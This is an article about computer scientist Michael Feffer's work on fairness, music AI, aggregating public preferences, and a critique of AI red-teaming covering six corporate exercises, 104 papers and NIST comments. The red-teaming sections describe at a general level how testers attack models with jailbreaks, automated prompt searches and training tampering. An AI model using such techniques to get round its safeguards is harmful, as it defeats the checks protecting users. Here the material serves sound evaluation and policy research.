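# Michael Feffer: career and research on AI evaluation and public participation in AI

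## Education, jobs and research interests

Michael Feffer is a computer scientist who studies how AI systems affect people and how much influence those people have over the systems. Feffer did doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Feffer's two main arguments, nearly always made with co-authors, are that current ways of letting people take part in AI development do not ensure that the resulting systems reflect those people's values, and that red-teaming, the practice of testing a system by attacking it, is too loosely defined to be relied on as much as it is.

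Feffer discussed public participation and AI evaluation together in a talk at the University of Maryland on 21 April 2026. In the abstract of *AI Alignment through Participation and Evaluation* (2026), Feffer called participation "poorly understood and operationalized by AI researchers and practitioners" and the existing mechanisms for it "insufficient to guarantee alignment". Feffer also described red-teaming as "an ill-defined process with highly variable inputs and outputs".

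Feffer uses *alignment* to mean the degree to which a system reflects the values of its stakeholders, including people who never use it but are affected by its decisions. In much of the AI safety literature, the term refers to the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intended.

*Participatory machine learning* covers methods meant to let the people a model affects influence how it is built and used. Suppose a city wants a model to rank applications for public housing. Its staff could show residents pairs of invented applicants, ask which should come first, and infer the residents' values from their answers. This is called preference elicitation. Because residents will disagree, the staff also need a way to combine their preferences into one decision rule, which is called aggregation. Alternatively, the city could bring residents into the design meetings and let them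 change the model's purpose or reject the model altogether. Both approaches count as participation, but they give residents very different amounts of power. In *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023) proposed ten axes for distinguishing such approaches.

In *red-teaming*, testers act as adversaries and try to make a system fail or cause harm. The term came to AI from military exercises and computer security. With generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video on request, a red-teamer typically writes prompts meant to elicit harmful output, such as instructions for making a poison. The tester may be a person or another AI model. This description doesn't specify which harms to look for, who should look for them, or when to stop, and Feffer's criticism starts from those gaps.

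The talk presents participation and evaluation as two approaches to the same goal. Feffer's two positions imply that neither, as currently practised, is good evidence that a product respects people's values, although developers can cite either one as evidence.

### From MIT to Cornell Tech

Feffer studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did undergraduate research with Randall Davis in its computer science and AI laboratory, and graduated in 2018 with a bachelor's degree in computer science and a Master of Engineering degree. Feffer did the master's work with Rosalind Picard and Ognjen Rudovic in the Affective Computing Group of the MIT Media Lab. Affective computing aims to build machines that recognise or respond to human emotion. Feffer's thesis was titled *Personalized machine learning for facial expression analysis*, and Feffer, Rudovic and Picard published a related paper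 the same year, *A Mixture of Personalized Experts for Human Affect Estimation*. A mixture of experts is a model that combines several specialised sub-models, with another component that sets the weight of each. Personalisation suits facial expression analysis because two people can show the same feeling quite differently, and a model fitted to the average may be inaccurate for both.

Feffer spent a summer on a web development project at the trading firm IMC Financial Markets. After MIT, Feffer worked for two and a half years as a software engineer at Mastercard Data & Services, doing work that ranged from building web applications to analytic research.

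In 2021 Feffer entered the doctoral programme in Societal Computing at Carnegie Mellon, part of the university's Software and Societal Systems Department. Hoda Heidari's biography for an MIT event lists Feffer as a doctoral student co-advised with Zachary Lipton. Heidari works on the societal side of machine learning and co-leads Carnegie Mellon's Responsible AI Initiative. Lipton is a machine-learning researcher whose group, the ACMI Lab, included Feffer. Both advisers co-authored Feffer's main papers on participation and the 2024 paper on red-teaming.

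Feffer held a GEM Fellowship, from a consortium of universities and employers that supports graduate study in science and engineering, and an ARCS Scholarship, from a foundation that supports science students. A Fairness in AI award from the US National Science Foundation and Amazon paid for part of the research.

During the doctorate, Feffer interned at IBM Research in 2021 and 2023, at Spotify in 2024, and from December 2024 at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon with a large cybersecurity practice. Feffer therefore criticises how companies test AI and consult the public with experience of working inside companies. Feffer's most recent red-teaming paper has nine authors, four of whom are at Google.

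In the summer of 2025, Feffer's CV gave May 2026 as the expected completion date for the doctorate, and the biography for the Maryland talk in April 2026 still described Feffer as a fifth-year PhD student. Feffer's latest listed affiliation, as of November 2026, is Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City. It appears in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), with a note that Feffer completed the work while at Carnegie Mellon.

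Feffer's stated interests narrowed over the same years. As a fourth-year student, Feffer listed algorithmic fairness, music information retrieval, participatory machine learning, AI for social good, and the ethics and evaluation of generative AI. The 2026 biography gives fairness, participation and the evaluation of generative AI as the primary areas and no longer lists music.

### Fairness, music and prompts

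Feffer's fairness research grew out of the connection with IBM. A bias mitigator alters a model's training data, its training or its predictions so that outcomes differ less between groups. A common measure of this difference is disparate impact, which is the rate at which the disadvantaged group gets the favourable outcome divided by the rate for the privileged group. A value of 1 means parity, and researchers usually treat anything under 0.8 as unfair. For instance, disparate impact was 0.45 in a set of evaluations of university teaching assistants, with native English speakers as the privileged group.

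The effect of a bias mitigator can vary widely with how the data is split, so a model that looks fair in training can be unfair in use. Ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models, are a standard way to make accuracy more stable. In *Navigating Ensemble Configurations for Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues tested whether they also make fairness more stable, combining eight mitigators with four kinds of ensemble on 13 datasets. The ensembles mostly did. For mitigators that adjust the data before training, adding bagging (many copies of a model, each trained on a random resample) cut the volatility of disparate impact from 0.38 to 0.19 on the study's standardised scale. Average fairness fell slightly, from 0.73 to 0.69, and mitigation generally reduced predictive performance with or without an ensemble.

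No single combination performed best in every case, so Feffer and colleagues summarized the results in a diagram that recommends a starting configuration based on a dataset's size, its initial fairness and the metric the user cares about. They checked the diagram by redrawing it with one dataset left out at a time, and judged it relatively robust, which seems generous. The recommendations stayed the same for six of the 13 omissions, but dropping a German credit dataset replaced all three recommendations on every metric checked, and one of the diagram's four branches rests on only two datasets. On both datasets about criminal reoffending, the configuration recommended for predictive performance scored an F1 of zero, meaning it correctly identified no positive cases. The diagram is useful as an easy first guess, but anyone following it would need to test the result.

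Most papers in the field used a handful of datasets, so thirteen was already a lot. In *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification* (2023), Hirzel and Feffer tried to raise that standard with 20 short functions. Each function fetches one dataset, or tells the user how to download it, and supplies machine-readable fairness notes on which outcome counts as favourable, which attributes need protection and who belongs to the privileged group. For the German credit data, the favourable outcome is a "good" rating and the privileged groups are men and people aged 26 or over. Hirzel and Feffer wrote that these choices should come from careful consultation with stakeholders, so they kept the format easy to edit.

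Feffer has also done music research. With Chris Donahue of Carnegie Mellon, Feffer worked on matching recordings to scanned sheet music, so that software can track which bar is being played. Music researchers call this alignment, a use of the word unrelated to aligning AI with human values. Repeat signs are the main obstacle, because the player jumps back on the page while the recording continues. An earlier system tried to detect the jumps automatically. In *Just Label the Repeats for In-The-Wild Audio-to-Score Alignment*, Bukey, Feffer and Donahue (2024) proposed having a person click on the repeat signs instead, which takes seconds.

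They measured accuracy as the share of playing time in which the software's position was within half a bar of the true one. On 13 real recordings, accuracy rose from 33% with the earlier system to 82% with theirs. Most of that gain came from better processing of the score and the audio, which reached 72% without human help. The clicks made a difference only on the two pieces with repeats, where they raised accuracy from 20% to 83%. Two pieces is a small sample, but the clear mechanism makes the direction of the result hard to doubt. Asking people for more, such as the outline of every bar and the clef and key, raised overall accuracy only to 88%.

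The other music papers are closer to Feffer's concern with harm. Musical deepfakes are tracks that imitate a well-known artist's voice, typically without the artist's involvement. *DeepDrake ft. BTS-GAN and TayloRVC* (Feffer, Lipton and Donahue, 2023) surveyed two leading sources of the models that make them, the AI Hub server on Discord and the website Uberduck, and found models of hundreds of artists across styles and levels of success. The paper examined the communities behind musical deepfakes, whereas the press had mostly covered a few viral songs. Feffer was also one of nine authors, led by William Agnew, of *Sound Check* (2024), an audit of the datasets used in audio AI. *SCENEBench* (2026), a benchmark for audio understanding, cites the audit. In 2023, Feffer, Nikolas Martelaro and Heidari also tried out the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, as a classroom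 tool.

The second stint at IBM led to a method for choosing prompts. People often assemble the instructions for a language model from reusable pieces, perhaps a line about tone and then a rule about what to refuse. Ten pieces allow 1,023 combinations, and each extra piece doubles the number, so testing them all soon becomes impractical. Feffer, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Exploration with Prompt Regression*, predict how a combination will behave from how its pieces behave alone:

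$$\log \pi(y \mid s, x) \approx \sum_{k \in s} \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_{m \in s} \lambda_m} \, \log \pi(y \mid p_k, x)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives answer *y* to input *x* under the combined prompt *s*. The right side is a weighted average of the same quantity for each piece *p<sub>k</sub>* alone, where the weight λ<sub>k</sub> measures how strongly that piece influences the output. Finding the weights requires running the model once with each piece alone and once with all of them together, so ten pieces need eleven prompts rather than 1,023. A second step uses the weights to pick the subset of pieces that makes the desired answers most likely.

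The shortcut relies on the assumption that dropping one piece of a prompt leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged. Feffer and colleagues took this assumption, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. To test it, they predicted how models would respond to prompts with two, three and four pieces, and the predictions generally matched the models' actual behaviour closely. Larger models were harder to predict on a sentiment task but easier on a hate-speech task, so size had no consistent effect. All the models were Meta's Llama 2 chat models, which are now several generations old, and pieces of a prompt may well interact more in newer models.

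## Why asking people for their preferences may not give them a fair say

Feffer's work on participation starts from a proposal for settling moral questions that people disagree on. A self-driving car whose brakes have failed might have to either hit a wall, killing its passengers, or swerve into pedestrians. Philosophers have never agreed on a rule for such cases. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad et al., 2017) proposed asking a very large number of people what the car should do, fitting a model to each person's answers, and averaging the models.

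The answers came from the Moral Machine, an MIT website that shows each visitor 13 dilemmas and asks which of two outcomes the car should choose in each. It was built to study how people judge such cases, but Noothigattu and colleagues realised that its data, about 18 million answers from 1.3 million people, could also be used to make decisions. They described each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls, elderly men or dogs would die. For each person, they estimated a weight for every number, so that the outcomes the person preferred would tend to score higher. This list of weights is the person's preference vector. In an emergency, the car would score its options with the average of all 1.3 million vectors and choose the one with the highest score.

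There is a good case for averaging. A car can't consult a million models in the split second it has to decide, but engineers can compute the average in advance. Averaging also avoids an old problem in social choice theory, that different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their model of preferences, all the common voting rules would accept the option that scores highest on the averaged vector, so nobody has to choose among the rules. Little seems to be lost in the averaging. The researchers compared the result with a Borda count, in which voters give options points according to rank, using votes sampled from the individual models. The two methods picked the same winner in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% with ten.

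Noothigattu and colleagues also limited the proposal to cases where every technical and legal option has failed. They acknowledged that visitors to the website may have answered carelessly, but expected much of that noise to cancel out. They also acknowledged that the average visitor made only about 14 comparisons. In simulations, models learned from 30 comparisons per voter picked the right collective winner 84% of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 92%.

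### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how much influence a minority has over such an average. They imagined a population of two groups, each of whose members all agree with one another. Each group therefore has a single preference vector, which they treated as an arrow of length 1 because only its direction affects which option scores higher. The groups agree on every case if their arrows point the same way and disagree on every case if the arrows point in opposite directions. For angles in between, the share of cases they disagree on is the angle divided by 180 degrees, as long as the cases point evenly in all directions.

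Call the angle between the groups *t* and the minority's share of the population *a*. If everyone answers truthfully, the average lies at an angle *p* from the majority's arrow, where

$$\tan p = \frac{a \sin t}{1 - a + a \cos t}$$

and the minority gets its way in *p*/*t* of the disputed cases. Take a minority of 30% whose arrow is at 90 degrees to the majority's. Then tan *p* is 0.3/0.7, *p* is about 23 degrees, and the minority wins 23/90 of the disputes, or 26%. The table gives the results for the same minority at other angles, including what happens when both groups answer strategically.

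| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins if all are truthful | Disputes the minority wins if all are strategic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 0% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 0% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 0% |
| 160° | 89% | 9% | no stable result |

Even when everyone answers truthfully, the minority always wins less than its 30% share. The gap is small when the groups mostly agree and grows as they disagree more, because opposing arrows partly cancel out and what remains points mostly in the majority's direction.

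People who know how their reports are averaged may do better by exaggerating. Suppose the two groups' true preferences are 60 degrees apart and the majority is truthful. If the minority reports an arrow 115 degrees from the majority's instead of 60, it wins 42% of the disputes rather than 28%. But the majority can exaggerate too, and it has more weight. Feffer and colleagues proved that whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that moves the average exactly onto its own true preferences. If the minority is truthful, the majority only has to shift its report about 22 degrees away from the minority's.

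They then looked for a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, which here means a pair of reports where neither group could do better by changing only its own. Since the majority can always get everything it wants, it must win every dispute in any such equilibrium. The minority ends up reporting an arrow at right angles to the majority's true one, and the majority leans away just far enough to cancel it. An equilibrium exists only if

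$$t < 180^\circ - \arcsin\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)$$

For a minority of 30%, the limit is about 155 degrees. Beyond it, at least one group always has a reason to change its report, so the outcome never settles. The limit falls as the groups get closer in size, to about 125 degrees for a minority of 45%.

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that none of this requires people to conspire, as long as each person knows the direction of the average and the relative size of the groups, which is a lot to know. Visitors to the Moral Machine were playing an online game and had little reason to lie, so the strategic result probably doesn't describe them. The result is more worrying when participants know what is at stake, as residents would if their answers decided who gets public housing.

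### How much depends on the two groups

Feffer and colleagues treated each group as uniform, which real groups are not, to isolate the effect of averaging. They wrote that the problems "do not simply disappear" when opinions vary within a group. That is probably right, but the size of the gap, and even its direction, can change. When members of a group disagree, their arrows partly cancel, so the group's average arrow is shorter and has less influence.

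Suppose the majority is so divided that its average arrow has a length of only 0.7, while the 30% minority is united and at 90 degrees to it. The minority then wins 35% of its disputes with the majority's average view, more than its share. If the minority is the divided group instead, it wins only 19%. Averaging therefore favours the more united group. A model with uniform groups leaves out this effect, and it also leaves out people who side with the majority on one issue, such as whether to spare the young, and with the minority on another.

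How fair averaging looks also depends on the standard of comparison. Feffer and colleagues compare the minority's wins with its share of the population, but an ordinary majority vote on each case would give a uniform minority no wins. Averaging truthful answers is generous by comparison. With a 30% minority, the average sides with the minority whenever the gap between the two options in the minority's scores is more than 7/3 times the gap in the majority's. The minority therefore wins the cases that it cares about a lot and the majority cares about little. Someone could reasonably prefer this to a fixed quota of wins. But it requires comparing how strongly different people feel, and giving every arrow a length of 1 assumes an answer to that question.

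On the real data, the averaged model matched the Borda count in 98.2% of tests. With only two options, a Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so the model departed from majority rule in fewer than 2% of tests. In the two-group model, a 30% minority at 60 degrees would cause a departure in about 9% of all cases. Either the website's visitors weren't split into two camps like these, or their answers were noisy enough to hide the split.

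Feffer and colleagues considered two other ways to combine preferences. One is to take the median of each weight separately, which removes the incentive to lie in their two-group setting. But the median person in that setting always belongs to the majority, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is truthful. The other is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and applies that person's preferences to everyone. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30% minority has a 30% chance that one of its members is picked. Economists have known about this method for decades and mostly dislike it, because it leaves so much to chance and ignores everyone but the person picked. It is also proportional only on average. If a carmaker drew one name for its whole fleet, one group would win every dispute.

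Feffer and colleagues didn't recommend either method. They concluded that better voting rules are "no panacea" for conflicts between values, and that participatory systems may also need ways for people to debate and reconcile their differences.

### Beyond collecting preferences

The averaging result is about how to combine people's preferences, but other critics doubt that preferences are the right starting point. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) used the example of algorithms that assign students to schools. They argued that when places are limited, satisfying individual preferences as well as possible may get in the way of social justice. For instance, a family can rank the schools on offer but can't use the ranking to ask for better ones.

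*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) makes a different objection, that averaging people's moral judgments tends to reproduce the prejudices of the majority, such as hostility to Roma people in parts of Europe. Averaging many guesses works well for the weight of an ox because anyone can check the weight, but moral questions have no such answer to converge on. Fairer voting rules, such as letting one randomly chosen person decide, have the same problem because that person may share the prejudice. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes growing concern among philosophers about treating preferences as if they were values.

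Feffer's survey of participatory methods examines the step from structured preference elicitation to participatory design. It has ten axes for judging the participation of non-technical stakeholders, which Feffer and colleagues based on a literature review and a comparison of several existing methods.

Noothigattu and colleagues discuss two projects that show how much such methods can differ in practice. In one, researchers asked 289 online workers to compare simplified types of kidney patient, and used the answers to break ties between sets of transplants that matched equally many patients. In the other, a Pittsburgh charity called 412 Food Rescue wanted to decide which organisations should receive donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff compared the options, many answering as many as 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.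 The charity's participants had a direct interest in the outcome and influenced the main decision, whereas the online workers influenced only the ties.

Other researchers have also found problems with participation. Kim, Balloli and colleagues, in *RelAItionship Building*, describe finding and engaging all the relevant groups as a practical challenge. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, warn that participatory design can reproduce injustice even when the designers mean well. These findings support Feffer's view that a system doesn't necessarily reflect people's values just because they were consulted. They don't show that consultation is useless, and some projects now give the public more to decide. Draxler, Mehr and Kern, for example, gathered public input on the design of a machine-learning pipeline, where fairness, privacy and performance can conflict.

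### Do people's priorities stay put?

Any method that collects preferences assumes that people would give roughly the same answers on another day. A classroom study by Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, bears on this assumption, although it was designed to test a teaching method: whether reading about past failures would make students more aware of the harm AI can do. At the time, the database held reports on more than 400 incidents, such as crashes involving self-driving cars.

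The study took place during the first lecture of a graduate elective on the ethics of machine learning. Each student looked through ten incidents, chose one, and noted who was responsible, who was harmed and what happened afterwards. Teams of four then searched for an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it. The students filled in one questionnaire before the lecture and another within three days after the activity. Thirty-six students completed at least one questionnaire and 30 completed both.

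Two thirds of the students said the activity had made them more motivated to take the course, and none said it had made them less motivated. Both questionnaires also asked which value was the most urgent to address in AI. Among the 30 students who answered twice, the number choosing safety rose from 9 to 12 and accountability from 3 to 6, while fairness fell from 9 to 6 and transparency from 6 to 3. Feffer and colleagues suspected that the database had caused the shift, since it held many reports of accidents and few of anyone facing serious consequences. Of the 31 incidents students picked out, 16 concerned safety.

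The evidence for a shift is weak. Two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.22 and 0.34, so changes of this size could easily be due to chance. Feffer and colleagues called these values "somewhat close" to the usual threshold of 0.05, but both are well above it. They were right that 30 students are too few to detect a modest effect. The study had no control group, so an ordinary lecture on AI ethics might have had the same effect. Two of the three researchers also taught the course, and they acknowledged that students may have felt obliged to support the research.

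For preference elicitation, it matters more that 12 of the 30 students changed their answer between the questionnaires. Either the database changed their minds, which would mean that what people have just read affects the values they report, or many of them would have answered differently anyway. In both cases, a single survey is an unreliable record of what they value, even though they were graduate students who had chosen to study the subject.

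The first questionnaire also asked how machine-learning experts could promote the values the students had chosen. Students suggested better training, more diverse teams, safety standards and more testing. Fewer than three students mentioned working more closely with people outside the field, such as the communities a system affects. It seems that future developers don't think of participation unless somebody brings it up.

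### The case for aggregating anyway

The best reply to this is that someone always has to combine conflicting preferences. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, Stanford teaching materials on the subject, treats every technical choice in learning from preferences as a choice about fairness. Even the method for selecting the next question affects whose views get heard. Developers have to make these choices, whether or not they do so consciously. If a carmaker refuses to average the public's views, its own engineers will decide how the car behaves. A 30% minority that wins 21% of its disputes may be better off than it would be if the engineers decided.

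On this view, the flaws that Feffer, Heidari and Lipton found are reasons to design a better rule. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) take this approach in *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*. They point out that most participatory projects are built for one setting and are hard to reuse elsewhere, and propose a general framework for balancing the preferences of stakeholders who disagree.

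*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025) offers a more modest defence that seems harder to refute. It accepts that context shapes preferences and that surveys seldom capture them objectively. It therefore treats computed collective judgments as a tool that can help people discover where they agree and make sense of where they don't, and it warns against using them to make binding decisions. The averaging result is a much weaker objection to this use, because people have less to gain from exaggerating when the output is only advice, and a minority that loses out in the average can still argue its case afterwards.

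But this defence removes what made the original proposal attractive. There is no time for a discussion once a car's brakes have failed, so somebody has to turn the advice into a binding rule beforehand, and the minority's influence depends on how they do it. Feffer and colleagues face the same difficulty. They suggest that deliberation alongside voting could lead to better results than voting alone, but some disagreement will usually remain afterwards, and they don't recommend a rule for settling it.

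## The argument that red-teaming can become security theater

In 2023 the US government relied heavily on red-teaming to find out whether AI systems cause harm. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October, mentioned red-teaming eight times. It directed companies to share the results of red-team tests on certain high-risk models with the government, and it gave NIST, the federal standards agency, until July 2024 to write guidelines for such tests.

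The order defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", usually by a dedicated team using adversarial methods. The flaws could range from discriminatory output to a potential for misuse. This definition would cover both a company that pays strangers to provoke a chatbot for half an hour and one that gives biologists six months with a model whose safeguards it has switched off.

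In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Anusha Sinha, Wesley Deng, Lipton and Heidari asked whether a practice this loosely defined could serve as a basis for regulation. They objected that the order's definition didn't settle which risks red-teaming can catch, who should take part besides the developers, what resources the testers need, how they should report their findings, or whether red-teaming is enough on its own. They posted the paper in January 2024, and in October it won the best paper award at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the winners of the #AIES2024 best paper awards* (2024).

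President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to NIST's page *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The practical effect was less clear because many of the actions it had prompted were already under way, as the law firm Hunton explained in *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*. A new order three days later told Trump's advisers to look for any that conflicted with the new policy. What counts as red-teaming also matters outside the US, because the European Union's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" disclose their adversarial testing, as Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) note in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*.

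### Six exercises and 104 papers

Feffer and colleagues studied six recent red-teaming exercises, which they found by searching public reports and news stories. Five were company tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, and Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2. The sixth was a public competition at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models.

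The exercises had little in common. Microsoft and OpenAI used early results to decide what to test next, while the other four exercises had a single round. Anthropic tested Claude 2 for risks to national security, but most exercises had much broader goals, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. The testers also differed, and Feffer and colleagues found that the choice of testers affected the resources available and the risks found.

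| Testers | Time and access | Effect on the results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts whom the company picked | Few limits on time, with two exercises lasting 6–7 months; sometimes a model without safeguards | More detailed work, on risks that depend on who the experts are |
| Crowdworkers or members of the public | About 30–50 minutes per task; no access to the model's internals | A focus on harms that are easy to trigger |
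| Other language models | Limits on computing power and the number of prompts; usually full access to the model's internals | Only the kinds of offensive output that the automatic judge has learned to recognise |

A broad goal, which organisers hoped would lead testers to explore many different risks, could have the opposite effect when time was short. Some testers in the Claude 1 exercise kept returning to the same area because harmful output was easy to produce there. Thousands of successful attacks can therefore cover only a few kinds of harm and leave untested those that take more skill or patience to elicit.

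The organisers published specific examples of harmful output for only three of the six exercises. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from the Claude 1 exercise, and the reports on GPT-4 and Gopher included some examples. Companies have a reason to withhold successful attacks, since publishing them could help real attackers. But no organiser gave the full cost of an exercise either, though this would be fairly safe to publish. Without it, outside groups can't easily tell whether they could afford a similar test.

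All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues suspected that a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release because they have conflicts of interest, while outside testers usually lack the power to block one. Releasing a model after fixing its problems can be the right decision, but the companies often left out the details of their repairs, so outsiders could not judge whether the fixes had worked.

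Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis relies on what companies chose to disclose. This weakens their claim that red-teaming is "ill-structured", because a company may follow a detailed procedure that it never publishes. It hardly affects their finding that disclosure is poor, since that finding is about the public record itself. The six exercises, found through reports and news stories, are also a small and unrepresentative sample, and all the models are now long out of date.

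The literature survey covered 104 papers. In 20 of them, people wrote or collected the attacks by hand, and in 42 they used AI to help generate or judge test cases. Another 14 used automated searches that keep altering a prompt until something goes wrong, and 28 targeted a specific weak point, such as the training data or poor support for less common languages. Some papers assumed that an attacker could only type prompts, and others that the attacker could tamper with the model's training.

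This variety partly reflects how Feffer and colleagues searched. They looked for papers on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) as well as red-teaming, and they included work on defences. Such a collection was unlikely to share a definition, and their statement that researchers had described all these approaches as red-teaming is too strong. The case studies are better evidence of confusion over the term.

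Feffer and colleagues also divided the papers by type of risk. They coined *dissentive* for risks whose definition and seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and *consentive* for risks that they thought everyone would recognise in any context, such as leaks of private data. Sixty-nine papers dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. Feffer and colleagues took this as a sign of "undue effort" on dissentive risks, but a count of papers can't show that, because people may disagree about hate speech and still be right to study it a lot. The two categories are also hard to separate, as Feffer and colleagues partly concede. They treated phishing material as unacceptable in any situation, yet many companies send their own staff fake phishing emails as training.

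### What companies and experts told NIST

In December 2023, NIST asked for public comments on how to carry out the order. In the longer online version of their paper, Feffer and colleagues analysed those comments. Many companies and civil society groups agreed that the order had defined red-teaming too vaguely. Google described the term as "often used as a catch-all" for safety testing, and even companies that had red-teamed their own models wanted concrete guidance. Their support is useful because they do the work, but they also have their own reason to want a clear standard, since they could use it to judge when they have done enough.

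Organizations agreed less on who should do the testing. Google wanted rules to call for outside testers only "where necessary and technologically feasible", and thought companies needn't publish most of the flaws they found. Mozilla wanted independent audits, and the Center for AI Safety wanted red teams to include both skilled jailbreakers and people representative of the expected users. Feffer and colleagues accused many technology companies of deflecting their responsibilities on this point. The accusation had some basis, since Google didn't explain how to judge what is feasible. But Google also asked for time to fix flaws before reporting them, which is reasonable if publication would help attackers.

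Carnegie Mellon held an expert meeting in February 2024 to help NIST with the guidelines. The speakers included staff from NIST, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and the AI company Hugging Face, and Heidari presented the findings from the six cases. The university's white paper, *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), concluded first that effective red-teaming needs a working definition that covers its scope and limits. The discussion showed that such a definition was still far off, as one panel of researchers was still asking whether red-teaming has to be adversarial or whether any search for flaws would count.

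### The thesis and the question bank

Feffer and colleagues objected to presenting red-teaming, as public sources define it, "as a panacea for every possible risk". They thought this verged on security theater, meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. However, in all six cases red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They described it as potentially "a valuable big-tent idea" and accepted that companies may use it effectively in private.

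Red-teaming can therefore improve a model without showing that it is safe. A team that finds 50 flaws and fixes them has made the model better, but it doesn't know how many flaws it missed. The computer security researcher James Anderson made this point in 1972 about "tiger teams", which tried to break into computer systems to find their weaknesses. He wrote that if such a team failed to get in, the security of the system was unknown.

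Feffer and colleagues proposed a bank of questions to make red-teaming exercises easier to judge. Before an exercise, the organisers should state which version of the model they will test, its safeguards, the threat model and specific vulnerability they have in mind, how they will measure success, and who is on the team and why. The questions about the exercise itself cover the testers' time, computing power, instructions, methods and access to the model, and whether these resources match a real adversary's. Afterwards, the organisers should say what they found, who can read the report, what the exercise cost, whether it met its goals, and who will fix the problems and check the fixes.

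The Claude 1 exercise is a good test case for the questions because Anthropic published so much about it in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022).

| Phase | Question | Answer in the public record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | Which model did they test? | Research models in three sizes and four types, with different safety measures |
| Before | What was the threat model? | Harmful output in general |
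| Before | How much risk is acceptable? | No clear answer |
| During | Who were the testers, and what could they use? | Crowdworkers with limited time and no access to the model's internals |
| During | What instructions did they get? | Anthropic described them in detail |
| After | What did they find, and who can see it? | All 38,961 attacks, open to anyone |
| After | What did it cost? | The hourly pay, but not the total |
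| After | Do the safety measures work? | Partly: models trained with human feedback got harder to attack as they got larger, but the other three types did not |
| After | Who must fix the remaining problems, and who checks? | No clear answer |

Anthropic documented its testers' work well but left unclear how much risk is acceptable and who has to act on the results. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would most want to know these two things. The results also may not apply to Claude, because Anthropic tested research models in 2022 and released Claude to the public in 2023.

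The question bank also has no pass mark, so as it stands it would make security theater easier to spot without preventing it. A company could answer every question honestly and still have run a poor test. For example, the organisers have to say whether the testers' resources matched a real adversary's, but the bank sets no consequence if they didn't. Feffer and colleagues called the bank a starting point and left its evaluation and any scoring system to future work.

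### Would a standard help?

Others had already warned against relying on red-teaming alone. Shortly after the DEF CON competition, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argued that a testing rule without a shared definition of red-teaming would be wide open to interpretation. It also noted that attacking a chatbot with prompts does not test for familiar security problems, such as model theft. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) called for clear outcomes, disclosure, and the use of other methods alongside red-teaming. Feffer and colleagues cited this brief and reached much the same conclusions, mainly adding evidence from actual exercises.

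Data & Society, a research institute in New York, was more sceptical of standards in its 2025 report. Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. Like Feffer and colleagues, they found that practitioners disagreed about methods and even about what counts as a failure, but they valued the disagreement. They thought red-teaming should be a way to think critically about an organisation's routines, and that following a fixed routine could defeat that purpose. They quote Gregory Fontenot, a former head of the US military's red-team school: "When you hear 'best practices,' run for your lives." Fontenot's example was the *Titanic*, whose builders and crew had followed best practices.

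One of their cases involves a problem that a standard might miss. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about the rules on bereavement fares. The customer relied on it, and a Canadian tribunal later held the airline liable. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, and a red team looking for hate speech or bomb recipes would probably not have found the problem. The question bank would have helped only if someone had already listed wrong refund advice as a risk. Singh and colleagues want the public to discuss such experiences and decide together what level of safety people can reasonably expect.

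Their report also connects red-teaming to the problems with participation, since people at public red-teaming events can look for faults in a finished system but have no say in what gets built. Singh and colleagues compare this to flagging posts on social media, where a complaint becomes another label in a dataset. Feffer's work on participation describes the same imbalance, in which people supply data and others make the decisions.

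Even so, the two positions overlap. Singh and colleagues end their report with a list of design choices that covers what a team tests, who takes part and how, which are largely the same topics as in the question bank. Feffer and colleagues recognised that detailed instructions can bias testers towards the problems the organisers already expect. They also noted that none of the six exercises had combined a large crowd with open-ended instructions, more resources, and experts to help assess the results.

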